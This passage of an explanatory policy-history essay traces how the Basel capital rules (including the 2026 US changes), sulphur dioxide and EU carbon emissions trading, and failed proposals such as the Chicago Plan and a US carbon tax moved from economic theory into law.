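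The Committee agreed the output floor in December 2017, in the final part of Basel III. Under the floor, a bank that uses its own estimates must count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 per cent of the total under the Committee's standard weights. If a bank held only company loans with a standard weight of 100 per cent, estimating a 0.5 per cent probability of default would give a weight of about 70 per cent, which the floor would raise to 72.5 per cent. A lower estimate would not reduce the final weight any further.

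For trading, the Committee first required banks to add a second VaR, calculated from a period of severe losses. It later replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. VaR shows where the worst cases begin but not how bad they are.

### The case for much more equity

Anat Admati, of Stanford University, and Martin Hellwig, of the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, thought these reforms were far too weak. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) they proposed that a bank's equity should be 20 to 30 per cent of its total assets, many times what the leverage ratio required.

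Bankers usually reply that equity is expensive. Suppose a bank's assets of 100 earn 5 a year and it pays 4 per cent on its debt. With equity of 5, it makes 1.2 for its shareholders, a return of 24 per cent. With equity of 20, it makes 1.8, a return of 9 per cent. But if the assets lose 3 per cent of their value, shareholders lose 60 per cent of their money with equity of 5 and 15 per cent with equity of 20. Investors who face less risk should accept a lower return, as Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller had argued in 1958 for companies in general. Admati and Hellwig conclude that debt is cheap for banks mainly because interest is tax-deductible and creditors expect governments to rescue them. The public bears the cost of both advantages, so society would lose little if banks lost them.

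Some economists answer that deposits are useful because people want safe money they can withdraw at any time, and that much higher equity requirements would push lending outside the banks. This is a reasonable argument against requiring 30 per cent equity, but a weak justification for requiring only 3 per cent.

Timing and politics explain more. In November 2010, two months after the supervisors had settled the main numbers, Admati, Hellwig and eighteen other academics published a letter in the *Financial Times* calling for equity of at least 15 per cent of total assets. Admati and Hellwig's book followed in 2013. The theory had been available for half a century, but before the crisis nobody had turned it into a proposal that officials knew well. Governments also feared that banks would meet a high requirement by cutting lending during a weak recovery. The Institute of International Finance,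 which represents large banks, forecast that even the planned reforms would reduce output in the United States, the euro area and Japan by about 3 per cent by 2015. Official estimates were far smaller. The new requirement was still much higher than the old one, and most negotiators judged it by that comparison.

### The American reversal

American regulators proposed their version of the final Basel III rules, often called the "endgame", in July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. They estimated that it would raise the affected banks' equity requirements by 16 per cent. Banks campaigned unusually hard against it, running advertisements during televised football games. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a softer version that would raise requirements for the largest banks by 9 per cent, but the agencies never adopted it. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III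 Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives both figures.

Regulators appointed by President Trump replaced the plan with a new Basel proposal on 19 March 2026. By itself, the proposal would raise required capital at the largest banks by 1.6 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). But the agencies would also reduce the average surcharge on the eight most important banks from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent, and they had already loosened the leverage ratio for those banks in late 2025. The Federal Reserve also proposed easier stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. Together, the changes would cut the largest banks' requirements by about 6 per cent. Bowman calls this a modest recalibration and says requirements would remain above those of 2019. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC,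 was blunter in *Comptroller Gould Statement on Notice of Proposed Rulemakings* (2026), calling the March proposals a step in "resetting the risk tolerance for the banking system".

The reversal concerns how much capital banks must hold more than how they calculate it. Like the 2023 plan, the new one would stop the largest banks from using their own models to calculate capital for loans. But for trading, it would let banks with good enough data use their own models more widely than the international standard does.

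The March proposals were not yet final in early December 2026. The public comment period had closed on 18 June, when large banks were still asking for further reductions (Reuters, 2026, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*). The Federal Reserve's board approved the stress-test changes separately on 30 September, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives 10 December as the date of the board's vote on the remaining rules.

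## Emissions trading: from economics papers to the acid rain law and carbon markets

Emissions trading sets a legal cap on total pollution and divides it into allowances that polluters may buy and sell. Congress first used it on a large scale in 1990, to halve sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations. Of the economic ideas traced here, it came closest to the textbook route from paper to law, because economists described it in the 1960s, proved its main properties in 1972 and helped to draft the statute. The process still took more than twenty years. By 2012 the market Congress had created was barely active, while the European Union, which had at first resisted the idea, was running a much larger market for carbon dioxide.

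### A price for a fixed amount of pollution

In 1920, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax each ton of pollution by an amount equal to the harm done by the last ton released. Most economists agreed with him for the next forty years, but governments preferred to set legal limits for individual factories. Tietenberg, in *The Evolution of Emissions Trading*, describes the result as a standoff that the lawyers won.

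Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* gave economists another way to think about the problem by treating permission to cause harm as a right that people could define and trade. In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will keep fewer cattle when the damage costs more than the extra cattle earn. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay him to keep fewer. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the herd ends up the same size either way. Coase knew that bargaining is usually expensive, and a power station can't negotiate with everyone downwind. He did not propose a market in pollution permits.

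Thomas Crocker applied this to air pollution in 1966, and John Dales, a Canadian economist who had studied the Great Lakes, applied it to water in 1968. In their schemes, the government sets a limit on pollution, issues rights to pollute up to that limit, and lets polluters trade them. Cramton (2000), in *A Review of Markets for Clean Air*, quotes Dales's view that if a market can feasibly carry out a policy, "no policy-maker can afford to do without one".

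Suppose two plants each emit 5,000 tons a year, and the government wants to cut the total by 2,000. The first plant can cut up to 2,000 tons at $200 a ton, while cutting a ton always costs the second plant $600. The government could order each plant to cut 1,000 tons, or it could give each 4,000 allowances and let them trade. They might agree on a price of $400 an allowance.

| | Each plant cuts 1,000 tons | First plant cuts 2,000 tons and sells 1,000 allowances |
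|---|---|---|
| Cost to first plant | $200,000 | $400,000 − $400,000 = 0 |
| Cost to second plant | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Total cost | $800,000 | $400,000 |

Pollution falls by the same amount, the total cost halves, and each plant is $200,000 better off. The government does not need to know what the cuts cost at either plant. It would need to know those costs to set a limit for each plant that reduced pollution as cheaply, and the plants would have good reasons to exaggerate them.

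A tax of $400 a ton would produce the same cuts. But a tax of $150 would produce none, and one of $650 would produce too many, so a government that didn't know the costs would have to find the right rate by trial and error. At $400 a ton, the plants would also pay $3.2 million in tax on the 8,000 tons they still emitted. That is eight times the cost of the cuts, which helps explain why industry fought pollution taxes harder than free allowances.

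In 1972 David Montgomery proved that such a market could work in general. In the simplest case, a plant with a allowances chooses its emissions e to minimise

C(e) + p(e − a)

where C(e) is the cost of keeping emissions down to e and p is the price of an allowance. The plant keeps cutting until the next ton would cost more than p. Every plant faces the same price, so they all stop at the same marginal cost, and no rearrangement of the cuts could make the total cheaper.

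The number of allowances the plant was given, a, affects its profits but not its choice of e. If the government in the example gave the first plant 4,500 allowances and the second 3,500, the first would still make all the cuts, and the total cost would still be $400,000. The second plant would buy 1,500 allowances instead of 1,000. A legislature can therefore hand out allowances for political reasons, as Congress later did extensively, without raising emissions or the total cost of cutting them, provided that trading is cheap and competitive.

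Montgomery also dealt with pollution that does more harm in some places than in others. If a ton from a plant adds h₁ to the pollution in one town and h₂ in another, the plant should pay h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ for that ton, where p₁ and p₂ are the prices of pollution in the two towns. This requires a separate market for every place the government wants to protect. The 1990 law used one national allowance instead, and the difference eventually mattered in court.

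### Trials inside the EPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began experimenting with trading in 1974. By 1976 many regions were about to miss the deadlines set by the Clean Air Act of 1970, which meant the EPA would have to keep new factories out of them. Governors, mayors and many members of Congress found that unacceptable. Under the EPA's compromise, called an offset, a new factory could open if it got existing factories to cut their pollution by 120 per cent of the amount it would add. Congress endorsed offsets in 1977.

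The agency also allowed "bubbles", which treated all the chimneys in a plant as one source. A company could exceed the limit at one chimney if it stayed far enough below the limit at another. *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2019) reports that the EPA had approved more than 50 bubbles by the mid-1980s, with estimated savings of over $430 million. An environmental group challenged the approach in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1984.

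Companies made little use of these schemes. Officials had to certify each reduction and usually approve each trade, states could decline to take part, and nobody knew how long the rules would last. In a 1988 article, two supporters of emissions trading asked why it was being held back.

Trading in the lead content of petrol worked much better. The EPA was reducing the amount of lead that refineries could add, and small refineries were struggling to keep up. From late 1982 a refinery that used less lead than the rules allowed could sell the difference to another refinery as credits, without asking permission. From 1985 it could also save credits for later. In each year of the programme, traded credits accounted for more than 60 per cent of the lead added to petrol. Leaded petrol disappeared faster than expected, and trading lowered the cost by about 20 per cent.

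The lead programme had no fixed cap on the total, but companies did trade, despite the practical objection that they would not. C. Boyden Gray, a lawyer who worked on the lead phase-out for Vice President George H. W. Bush, learned of the idea through the programme.

### The coalition of 1988 to 1990

Acid rain was partly a result of earlier clean-air rules. To meet limits on local pollution in the 1970s, electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys. These released sulphur dioxide so high up that it fell as acid hundreds of miles away. The acid damaged lakes and forests in the north-eastern United States and Canada.

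Members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills on acid rain before 1989, and none passed. Much of the sulphur that caused acid rain came from Midwestern power plants burning coal from the Midwest and Appalachia. The plants could reduce it by fitting scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, or by switching to cleaner coal from the West, which would put eastern miners out of work. A 1977 law backed by environmentalists and eastern coal states required scrubbers on all new plants, whatever coal they burned. Older plants were exempt, so companies kept them running. President Ronald Reagan opposed any limits on acid rain, and the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, represented the coal state of West Virginia.

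Project 88 began with a conversation among friends in New York in May 1988. McCauley, Barron and Coleman reconstruct it in *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* from interviews and the papers of Senator John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican. Heinz and his former schoolmate Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, wanted the presidential candidates to discuss the environment. They raised $100,000 in a day and hired Robert Stavins, an economist finishing his doctorate at Harvard. His first draft, ready by 10 August, proposed market methods for a range of environmental problems, including tradable permits to reduce acid rain.

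Project 88 had little effect on the campaign, but it proved very useful after Bush won in November. He had promised to cut acid rain, partly to attract suburban voters in swing states, but wanted to avoid costly regulation. Gray, now White House counsel, already knew Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). EDF employed economists at a time when the head of another environmental group called economics a form of brain disease. Gray brought Stavins, Krupp and EDF staff to the White House before the inauguration, and put EDF's staff to work on draft legislation.

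Byrd also gave up the Senate leadership in November. His successor, George Mitchell, came from Maine, one of the states that acid rain damaged most. Chan, Stavins and colleagues point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (2012) that no single crisis prompted the law, although the summer of 1988 was unusually hot and smoggy. The proposal was ready when an election and a change of Senate leader opened Kingdon's window.

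Most of the people in these meetings could not check Montgomery's proof, but they could understand a cost estimate. In March 1989, consultants for the EPA calculated that cutting emissions by 9 million tons through conventional regulation would cost $6–7 billion a year, and that even very limited trading would reduce this to $3.3 billion. Support from two respected senators of different parties also helped. Roger Porter, who led the White House team, recalled telling sceptical Democrats that trading was a Project 88 idea, not only the administration's.

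The most important part of the idea, the cap on total emissions, was nearly dropped. The White House's first legislative wording limited only the rate of emissions at the dirtiest plants. The EPA official managing the acid rain programme realised that "we had been talking past each other for months", Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade* reports. EDF refused to support a bill without a cap, since allowances would be worth little if total emissions could grow. Bush accepted the cap, although his chief of staff said it would shut down the economy.

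Bush also chose to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, rather than the 8 million his advisers recommended. By rough estimates, costs began to rise steeply somewhere between 7 and 8 million. But 10 million was the cut environmental groups had long demanded, it was about half of power-station emissions, and it was a double-digit number. Like the 8 per cent in the Basel Accord, it was not based on any calculation of benefits.

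Former Bush officials have said that the plan could not have passed without EDF's support. EDF lost some goodwill by giving it, and other members of the Clean Air Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, debated a motion to censure EDF. The plan also won support from those it would benefit. Letting companies choose how to cut sulphur favoured producers of low-sulphur coal, and Robert Grady, one of Bush's negotiators, described the new coalition behind the plan as western states, low-sulphur coal producers and the north-eastern states that suffered from acid rain. In 1990 the House of Representatives passed its bill by 401 to 21 and the Senate passed its own by 89 to 11. In November, twenty-four years after Crocker's paper, Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments, whose Title IV created the sulphur dioxide market.

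### Free allowances and the votes they bought

The government gave nearly all the allowances to electricity companies for free. Economists later argued that it should have sold them and used the money to cut taxes, but few people said so at the time. Companies already expected to spend billions cutting emissions, and the White House and Congress judged it politically impossible to also charge them for the remaining half of their emissions.

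The basic formula multiplied a plant's fuel use in 1985–87 by a standard emissions rate. Members of Congress then fought for exceptions. Companies that installed scrubbers could earn bonus allowances, which helped producers of high-sulphur coal, and plants in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois received extra allowances. Joseph Goffman, an EDF lawyer who had moved to a Senate committee, helped insert a provision that let the EPA scale back everyone's allocation so that these additions would not raise the total.

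Neither chamber of Congress voted separately on the allocation of emissions allowances. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Joskow and Schmalensee used hypothetical votes to compare the allocation with plausible alternatives and found that it would probably have won. They also saw clear signs of states seeking favours, though the pattern was more complicated than simple theories of such bargaining predict.

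Miners did less well than electricity companies. The EPA's consultants expected northern Appalachia to lose between 7,000 and 20,000 jobs by 2010. Byrd proposed paying displaced coal workers half their wages and benefits for three years, at an estimated cost of half a billion dollars. Bush threatened to veto the bill if it included this aid, and the Senate narrowly rejected Byrd's proposal. Allowances were a convenient way to compensate companies because, unlike help for workers, they did not appear in the federal budget.

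### A monitor on every chimney

The EPA's earlier schemes had required officials to judge whether each reduction was real. In spring 1989 Brian McLean, a career official at the agency, suggested dropping that requirement. Every plant would have a device that measured its emissions continuously, and at the end of the year the EPA would check that the plant held enough allowances to cover them. The agency would no longer choose technologies or approve trades.

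Under the law, each allowance covers one ton of sulphur dioxide, and companies can save unused ones. Plants report their measured emissions every quarter, and the EPA publishes emissions and allowance holdings. A company without enough allowances had to pay $2,000 for each missing ton, roughly ten times the usual market price in the early years, and give up the same number of allowances the following year. Compliance was close to 100 per cent. One participant in a 2011 workshop said he had opposed the emissions monitors because of their cost, but later thought they were central to the programme's legitimacy.

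Gorman and Solomon (2002), in *The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading*, observe that an emissions trading programme would have been inconceivable in the first half of the twentieth century because the necessary law, bureaucracy and technology did not exist. The EPA could read a plant's sulphur emissions directly from an instrument, but bank supervisors applying Basel II could not measure default risk this way. Any scheme for trading permits for AI computing power would need a comparably reliable way to measure that power.

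Companies were slow to start trading. John Henry, a friend of Gray's who had become an allowance broker, spent eighteen months trying to persuade one to buy. He then asked Gray whether the government could order the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, to go first. The Authority bought allowances at $250 a ton in May 1992.

### What the programme achieved

The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 dirtiest generating units. The second, from 2000, covered about 3,200 units and had a long-term cap of 8.95 million tons a year. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power-station emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although plants generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Emissions fell to the long-term cap in 2007.

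Companies made many of the cuts early to save allowances for the stricter second phase. In *From Obstacle to Opportunity*, EDF's own assessment, Aulisi, Dudek and colleagues (2000) put first-phase emissions 22 per cent below the basic allocation. Companies later used some of the saved allowances, so emissions exceeded the annual cap in the early 2000s.

In 1990 the EPA expected the programme to cost $6.1 billion a year. By 1998 an industry institute estimated the cost at $1.7 billion and an independent think tank at $1.1 billion. Estimates of how much trading saved compared with conventional regulation range from 15 to 90 per cent, because researchers compared the programme with different hypothetical alternatives. Companies also missed some of the cheapest emissions cuts. According to one study, costs in 1995 and 1996 were more than 50 per cent above the theoretical minimum.

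Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who helped create the programme. Stavins directed Project 88, and Richard Schmalensee served on Bush's Council of Economic Advisers. But the emissions and price data are public, and both men also describe several ironies that make the programme's success seem less the result of good design.

Most of the benefits came from fewer deaths from air pollution rather than from less acid rain. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in, and evidence that these particles kill people accumulated rapidly during the 1990s. Schmalensee and Stavins collect estimates that the reduction in deaths was worth $50–100 billion a year, against costs of $0.5–2 billion. They put the benefit to ecosystems at only about $0.5 billion, partly because acidified lakes recover slowly, although one study of the Adirondack mountains found a larger benefit.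 Congress had expected the benefits to be mainly ecological, and those alone might barely have covered the programme's costs.

Cheaper rail freight was one reason costs were low. Congress deregulated rail freight in 1976 and 1980, and the price of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants would have switched to this coal without any acid rain law. Such switching accounted for about a third of the early reductions in emissions, and the trading programme for two-thirds. Cheaper coal would also have reduced the cost of some conventional rules, but a law requiring scrubbers everywhere would have given companies little reason to use it.

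### How later rules emptied the market

Once researchers understood the danger of fine particles, a much lower cap looked worthwhile. But the 1990 law did not let the EPA lower it, because members of Congress distrusted the agency and companies wanted certainty. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed a law to tighten the cap, but it died in a Senate committee in 2005. His administration then tried to do the same by regulation, requiring plants in many eastern states to hand in more allowances for each ton. Allowance prices, which had been at or below $200 through 2003, rose above $1,200 in 2005.

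North Carolina, other states and some electricity companies sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from spoiling another state's air, and a plant that could buy unlimited allowances from anywhere might keep polluting its neighbors. On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The court later let the rule stay in force until the EPA replaced it. The 2011 replacement gave each state its own limit and allowed little trading between states. Plants had to meet those limits no matter how many national allowances they held, so hardly anyone needed to buy one. At the EPA's 2012 auction, allowances sold for 56 cents.

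The pollution did not return, and by 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons. But the allowances that companies had saved by cutting early lost most of their value. This was another case of time inconsistency, since the government had good reasons to change rules that companies had relied on.

### The right to pollute

Many environmentalists disliked trading on principle in 1990, and critics called it "morally bankrupt" and "a license to kill". The head of the Sierra Club told Heinz that it would create an immoral right to pollute. Heinz answered that companies had always had that right, and "now we're going to charge them for it". This was only partly true, since companies received most allowances free, though they did give up money whenever they used an allowance they could have sold. Wirth replied more carefully that nobody was proposing to end pollution altogether, so the decision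 was how much to allow and where.

The philosopher Michael Sandel put the objection better in a *New York Times* article in December 1997, when governments were discussing trading in greenhouse gases. He argued that a fine marks an act as wrong, whereas a fee is just a price. If companies and countries can buy permission to pollute, pollution loses its stigma and people lose the sense that everyone should share the sacrifice. Wirth's reply does not fully answer Sandel's objection, which concerns how people think about pollution as well as how much there is. But conventional permits also allow companies to pollute up to a limit, usually at no charge, and it is hard to see why they would preserve more stigma than a cap that halves the total. Congress partly addressed the objection by stating in the law that an allowance is not a property right, which also let the government cancel allowances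 without compensation.

A more practical worry was that a plant that buys allowances instead of cutting its emissions may leave its neighbours with dirty air. Before 1990, computer models predicted that the largest cuts would come from the big Midwestern plants, because cuts were cheapest there, and this is broadly what happened. Separate limits on local air quality also stayed in force. Researchers found no significant "hot spots" of high pollution. One 2005 study found that low-income groups gained slightly less than richer ones, while minorities gained more than average relative to cost, probably because many lived in cities.

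Avoiding hot spots is a low standard, though, because a ton of sulphur dioxide does more harm upwind of a large city than in an empty region, and the law gave both tons the same price. A 2018 study by H. Chan and colleagues concluded that the programme's emissions did more damage to health than the same total would have done under a uniform standard for every plant. Schmalensee and Stavins reply that such a standard had no chance of passing Congress, because its costs would have varied so much between plants. They are probably right about 1990, but that does not show that one national price was the best design for a market. Other economists have suggested making companies hand in more allowances where emissions do more harm.

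Much of this difficulty does not arise with carbon dioxide, since a ton has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released. But plants that burn coal or oil also release other pollutants, so people living nearby may still care which plants cut their emissions.

### Europe takes up an American idea

The European Commission first tried a carbon tax, which many American economists still prefer to trading. In 1992 it proposed a combined tax on carbon and energy, starting at the equivalent of $3 on a barrel of oil and rising to $10 by 2000. European tax laws need the agreement of every member government, so a single government could block the proposal. Britain objected to the Community setting taxes at all, some poorer countries feared for their growth, and industry lobbied hard against it. By the end of 1994 governments had given up on a common tax.

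When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the United States insisted that countries be able to trade their emissions quotas. European negotiators suspected that rich countries would buy cheap quotas from Russia and Ukraine, whose industries had collapsed, instead of cutting their own emissions. They accepted trading as part of the deal and then spent several years trying to restrict it.

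The Commission changed its mind about emissions trading faster than many governments did. It needed a way to meet the European target of cutting emissions to 8 per cent below 1990 levels, and a trading system counted as an environmental measure, which a qualified majority of governments could pass. Jos Delbeke, an economist in the Commission's environment department, led much of the work, and his team studied the American sulphur programme closely. The Commission published a discussion paper in March 2000. A year later President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which made European leaders keener to show that it could work. The Commission proposed a law in October 2001, and the EU adopted it in October 2003. Trading began in January 2005 and covered about 12,000 power stations and factories.

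The EU adopted emissions trading partly because its voting rules made a tax nearly impossible. Free allowances helped again. Governments had to give away at least 95 per cent of allowances in the first three years and at least 90 per cent in the next five.

### Too many allowances

The law let each government decide how many allowances its companies would get, subject to the Commission's approval. No government wanted to put its industry at a disadvantage. No one had reliable emissions figures for each plant either, so governments relied largely on what companies told them. The American program had begun with much better data and a total number of allowances set by law.

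In spring 2006 the first verified figures showed that companies had emitted about 4 per cent less in 2005 than their allowances covered. The surplus could have come from plants cutting their emissions as well as from governments issuing too many allowances. Traders had expected a shortage, and the price fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. Companies could not save these allowances for use after 2007, and by the end of that year they were worth a few cents each.

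Free allowances also produced large profits for European electricity companies. In a competitive market, a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so it adds the allowance's market value to the price of electricity even if it got the allowance for free. Most American electricity companies in 1990 could charge only their actual costs, so free allocation had looked harmless.

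The Commission cut the total number of allowances for 2008 to 2012, and companies could now save unused ones for later. The financial crisis reduced industrial output, and emissions fell by more than a tenth in 2009 while the supply of allowances stayed the same. Companies could also use cheap credits from projects in developing countries in place of allowances. By 2013 the surplus had passed 2 billion tons, more than a year's emissions, and the price had fallen below €5.

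Chan and colleagues had drawn the same lesson from the United States, that a cap fixed years in advance cannot respond when costs or benefits turn out differently. Europe was able to repair its system, though slowly:

- From 2013 a single European cap replaced the national ones, and power companies in most countries had to buy their allowances at auction.
- In April 2013 the European Parliament narrowly rejected a plan to delay the sale of 900 million allowances. It accepted a revised version a few months later.
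- Since 2019 a "market stability reserve" has withheld allowances from auction when the surplus is too large, and can release them when it is small. The EU later decided to cancel most of those in the reserve.
- A 2023 reform made the cap fall by more than 4 per cent a year, so that by 2030 emissions should be 62 per cent below their 2005 level.

The price passed €20 in 2018 and briefly passed €100 in early 2023. It was mostly between €55 and €85 in 2024 and 2025. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about half their 2005 level. Subsidies for wind and solar power, gas prices and weak industrial growth explain part of the fall. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the system had prevented about 1.2 billion tons of emissions between 2008 and 2016, even though prices were low. They suggested that companies cut emissions because they expected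 the rules to become stricter.

In late 2026 the system is in its twenty-second year. It also covers shipping and flights within Europe, and from 2026 shipping companies must account for all their covered emissions. Producers of steel, cement and some other materials will gradually lose their free allowances between 2026 and 2034. In return, since January 2026 importers of these goods have been liable for a carbon charge meant to match what European producers pay. The EU has postponed a second market, for heating and road fuels, from 2027 to 2028 because governments feared the effect on household bills. EU law also scheduled a review of the main system for 2026, and several governments and industries asked for looser rules ahead of it. The EU can adjust its cap, which the Americans could not do, but this also gives companies a reason to keep lobbying.

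### The American climate bill

In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey that would have created a carbon market for most of the American economy. The goal was to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. The Senate never voted on a matching bill, and its leaders gave up in July 2010.

Emissions trading had a much better record by then than in 1990, and both main presidential candidates in 2008 had supported it. Yet only 4 per cent of House Republicans voted for this bill, whereas 87 per cent of Republicans in Congress had voted for the 1990 law. Opponents called it "cap-and-tax", a label President Barack Obama had made easier to apply by proposing to auction every allowance. The bill itself would have auctioned only 15 per cent at first, but some participants in the 2011 workshop thought even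 that had hurt its chances.

Schmalensee and Stavins blame political polarisation, and describe trading as "collateral damage" in a wider fight over climate policy. Polarisation explains the party vote better than any flaw in trading does. But a carbon market also affects almost everything people buy, while the sulphur programme affected one industry and barely changed electricity prices. Coal mattered too, as 25 of the 44 Democrats who did not support the bill came from states that got more than half their electricity from it. The country was also in a deep recession, and most senators knew that any new energy cost would be unpopular.

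Some American states went ahead without Congress. A group in the north-east has auctioned carbon allowances to power stations since 2008. California opened a broader market in 2012, and in 2025 its legislature extended it to 2045.

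## What the economic cases share, and ideas that failed

The table compares the routes that the four economic ideas took into law.

| | Central bank independence | Inflation targeting | Basel capital rules | Emissions trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Kydland and Prescott, 1977; Rogoff, 1985 | None before adoption | None for the 1988 Accord | Crocker, 1966; Dales, 1968 |
| First law or accord | Germany, 1957; Maastricht Treaty, 1992; Britain, 1998 | New Zealand, 1989 | 1988 | United States, 1990 |
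| Years between | Germany's law came 20 years before the theory, Britain's 21 years after | Main theory came 6 to 8 years after the law | About 14 from the Committee's creation | 24 |
| Main carrier | Central bank governors; Ed Balls in Britain | Roger Douglas and his officials | Supervisors, then the Federal Reserve and Bank of England | Project 88, EDF and C. Boyden Gray |
| Crisis | Inflation of the 1970s, over before most of the laws | High inflation in New Zealand; currency crises in Britain and Sweden | Latin American debt, 1982 | None |
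| Source of credibility | Germany's low inflation | New Zealand met its target early | One published ratio; access to New York and London | Cost estimates; the lead programme |
| What changed on the way | A published instruction replaced Rogoff's conservative banker | Range moved from 0–2 to 1–3 per cent | Negotiators let weaker forms of capital count | Congress gave allowances away and added exceptions |
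| Later erosion | Attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor, 2025 | Threat of dismissal lost its force | Banks avoided the weights, then estimated their own | Later rules emptied the American market by 2012 |

In two of the four cases, inflation targeting and the 1988 Accord, practice or bargaining clearly came before academic research. Central bank independence is a mixed case, and only emissions trading clearly began with academic papers. Basel II used published research, but large banks had already adopted similar models. Economists often had the most influence after a policy's first adoption, when they explained why it worked and gave other countries a reason to copy it.

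### Three ideas that governments did not adopt

We cannot tell why ideas succeed by looking only at four that did. All four had determined advocates, for example, but rejected ideas may have had equally determined ones, and few people write histories of rejected ideas. The three proposals below had strong expert backing and failed. They are not a random sample either, since most failed ideas never get as far as a bill in Congress or a discussion at the Federal Reserve.

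**The Chicago Plan.** Banks normally keep a small part of their customers' deposits as reserves and lend the rest, so a run can bring down even a sound bank. Under the Chicago Plan, a bank would hold a dollar in cash or at the central bank for every dollar in its current accounts. Separate companies would lend money they raised by selling their own securities. The chemist Frederick Soddy had proposed full reserves in 1926, as Tavlas (2020) notes in *On the Controversy Over the Origins of the Chicago Plan*. A group of economists at the University of Chicago, led by Frank Knight and Henry Simons, took the idea to the American government.

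Eight University of Chicago economists sent a six-page memorandum to about forty people on 16 March 1933. Phillips (1992), in *The 'Chicago Plan' and New Deal Banking Reform*, quotes a postscript expressing the hope that the reader would not think them "quite looney". The agriculture secretary passed the memorandum to President Franklin Roosevelt within a week, but the banking crisis was already easing. Roosevelt had just closed every bank in the country, and by 16 March banks had been reopening for three days and the runs were almost over. In June Congress created federal deposit insurance, although Roosevelt had objected that it would reward unsound banks. About 4,000 banks failed in 1933 and only 61 in 1934.

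Senator Bronson Cutting introduced a bill for full reserves in June 1934, knowing it could not pass that session. The plan had a better chance with the administration's banking bill of 1935, which Lauchlin Currie, an economist who favoured full reserves, helped draft. Currie had worked out how to make the change without hurting the banks. If a bank had deposits of 100, reserves of 15 and loans of 85, the Federal Reserve would supply the missing 85 of reserves in return for an interest-free note, and the bank would keep earning interest on its loans. The bill would only have given the Federal Reserve unlimited power to set reserve requirements, which Currie hoped it would eventually use to raise them to 100 per cent. Senator Carter Glass, who disliked centralised control, had the power capped at twice the existing requirements.

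Cutting died in a plane crash in May 1935, and in July the Senate rejected a last attempt to add full reserves by 59 votes to 10. Positive Money, a British group that campaigns for similar reforms, has published the claim that the United States "almost adopted" the plan, which is hard to reconcile with that vote. But the plan made the administration's bill look moderate, and some Wall Street opponents of the bill reportedly kept quiet because they feared Congress would replace it with full reserves. Phillips concludes that the plan lost because of political expediency, not because anyone had refuted it. By 1935 deposit insurance had dealt with the bank runs, and the plan's remaining benefits were not urgent enough to justify a fight with the banks.

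**The carbon tax.** In January 2019 more than forty prominent economists proposed a tax on carbon dioxide emissions that would rise every year and replace some regulations, with all the revenue returned to citizens in equal payments. Harnish (2019), in *Taxing Away the Problem*, counts 27 Nobel laureates and four former chairs of the Federal Reserve among the first signatories, and more than 3,500 economists who signed later. The conservative climate group republicEn reported an estimate that, at $40 a ton, the tax would raise about $200 billion at first, enough to pay a family of four roughly $2,000.

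The proposal came closest to adoption in September 2021. *Carbon tax fight brews among Democrats* (Sobczyk, Koss and Dumain, 2021) describes how Ron Wyden, chair of the Senate Finance Committee, pushed for something very similar in his party's main spending bill. Janet Yellen, one of the original signatories, was Treasury secretary at the time. But the Senate was evenly divided, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote the Democrats needed, said a carbon tax was "not on the board at all". According to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*, a Democratic congressman doubted that any carbon pricing bill could win over even most House Democrats.

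In 2022 Congress passed about $370 billion in climate spending instead, mainly tax credits for clean energy. Inside Climate News' *After 25 Years of Futility, Democrats Finally Jettison Carbon Pricing* attributes the change partly to the political scientists Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, who argued that "carbon pricing has the politics backward" because it gives opponents a tax to attack before anyone has gained from the policy. Joseph Goffman, who had helped draft the acid rain law, recommended Mildenberger's case against carbon taxes to his followers.

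The tax also had less business support than it seemed. Exxon was a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, the group that organised the statement. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly recorded an Exxon lobbyist saying the company backed a carbon tax only because it knew that enacting one would be almost impossible (Los Angeles Times, *Exxon booted from carbon tax alliance after lobbying scandal*, 2021).

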